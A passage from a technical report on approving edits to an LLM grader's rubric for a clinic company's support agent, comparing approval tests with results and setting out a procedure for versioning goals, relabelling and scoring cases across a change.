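| 3 | Bad | The fix works; technical terms; tool calls | 1/3 |
| 4 | Good | Tool calls | 1 (blame) |

The company should keep the criterion about technical terms, because reply 1 would pass without it. The tool-call criterion catches no reply that the other criteria miss, and it fails reply 4, in which the agent made 25 calls but spent less than $3. The company should reject both edits and check the cost directly.

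Whenever "The fix works" catches one of these bad replies, another criterion catches it too, so a rule based on four labels alone would let the company delete its most important criterion. Asgari and colleagues therefore compared four approval tests, one of which also protects criteria based on their origin.

| Approval test | What it blocks | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | A whole revision that does noticeably worse on labeled reports | It accepted a revision that cut the share of correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% on other systems |
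| Protected origin | Changes to criteria that came from people or labels, and new criteria that fail more than half of all reports | It accepted harmful criteria that failed fewer reports, and one rubric passed only 83.3% of correct reports |
| Credit and blame | Deleting a criterion that alone catches a flawed report, and edits that fail more correct ones | It let revisions remove the criterion about omissions, and the rubrics then caught only 25% to 50% of them |
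| Credit and blame with protected origin | Everything that either test blocks | In one run, the share of correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3% |

The combined test kept nine of ten revision runs within 5 points of their starting quality. It also helped on two datasets with human labels. On answers and summaries based on supplied documents, the share of faithful responses that passed fell from 71.4% to 48.2% after two rounds of revision without a test, but stayed at 71.4% with the combined test. On summaries of conversations, the share fell from 78.4% to 58.8% without a test and to 68.6% with the combined test.

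Caution can also lead a company to reject a better rubric. In another run on the document-based responses, the test of credit and blame, used alone, accepted edits that let the rubric pass 85.7% of faithful responses, up from 71.4%, and catch slightly more unfaithful ones. The combined test rejected those edits because they changed protected criteria.

The clinic company would have to adapt these tests because its rubric adds up weighted points. It should recompute each reply's total with and without an edit and see which replies cross the pass mark. This works only if the verdict on one criterion doesn't depend on the others in the same call. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* reports little dependence: adding or removing neighboring criteria changed 2.1% to 3.5% of verdicts, while repeating the same grading changed up to 3.2%. But *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*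 (2026) treats it as a source of error when a grader judges several criteria together. Grading each criterion in its own call avoids the problem.

A more basic problem is that these tests preserve the existing standard, which a new goal is supposed to change. The cost criterion fails 76% of September's cases. It would fail many replies that staff had labeled good under the old document, and it would also exceed the limit of half of all reports. The tests would therefore block the edit the managers had asked for. For a new goal, staff have to relabel the replies before testing the edit against the new labels.

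### A procedure for the next change

1. Give the goals document, the rubric and the grader's settings a version number each, and store all three with every case, along with the verdict on each criterion. If an edit only adds a criterion that a program checks, removes a criterion or changes the weights, a program can then recompute the scores without another call to the grader.
2. Next to each edit, write down which changed line of the goals document it comes from. If no line has changed, the edit is a repair or a clarification, and it should go through the approval tests with the existing labels. A model may propose edits, but a person should approve them.
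3. Before switching, grade one batch of stored work under both versions. Change the rubric and the grader separately, so that each effect has its own figure.
4. Relabel the audit sample and the anchor set wherever the meaning of a criterion has changed. If "time zone" no longer counts as a technical term, staff only need to look again at replies that mention time zones. The cost criterion needs no human labels of its own, but staff do have to reconsider any overall label of good or bad.
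5. Start a new series when the old scores no longer answer the managers' present question, and set a new pass mark for it.

The clinic company should start a new series for version 2, because September's score of 78 doesn't show whether the agent handled cases at an acceptable cost. It can extend the new series back to September by grading that month's stored work under the new rubric. With the old grader, scores rise from 66 to 72 in the new series and from 78 to 82 in the old one. The apparent fall from 78 to 70 came from joining two different series. The 66 is a useful baseline, but the company shouldn't count it against the old agent, which wasn't told to limit costs.

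If a case is open when the document changes, the fairest rule is to score it under the version in force when the agent started it. If a case began on 29 September and had already cost $5 by 1 October, the new cost criterion shouldn't lower its score. If the company gives the agent the new document partway through a case, the company can score the later steps against the new goals and report those cases separately.

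New limits on harm need a stricter rule. Suppose the managers had instead forbidden the agent to include appointment times in replies. The company should apply that limit to every reply from that day on, including replies in older cases. It can still score the agent's earlier steps against the old document.

The company should group cases by the week they began and report each week's score only once all of its cases are closed or handed to human staff. Leaving out cases that were open on the day of the change would make the agent look faster than it is, because slow cases are the most likely to be open on any given day. The same bias affects the first days of the new series, when only quick cases have had time to close.
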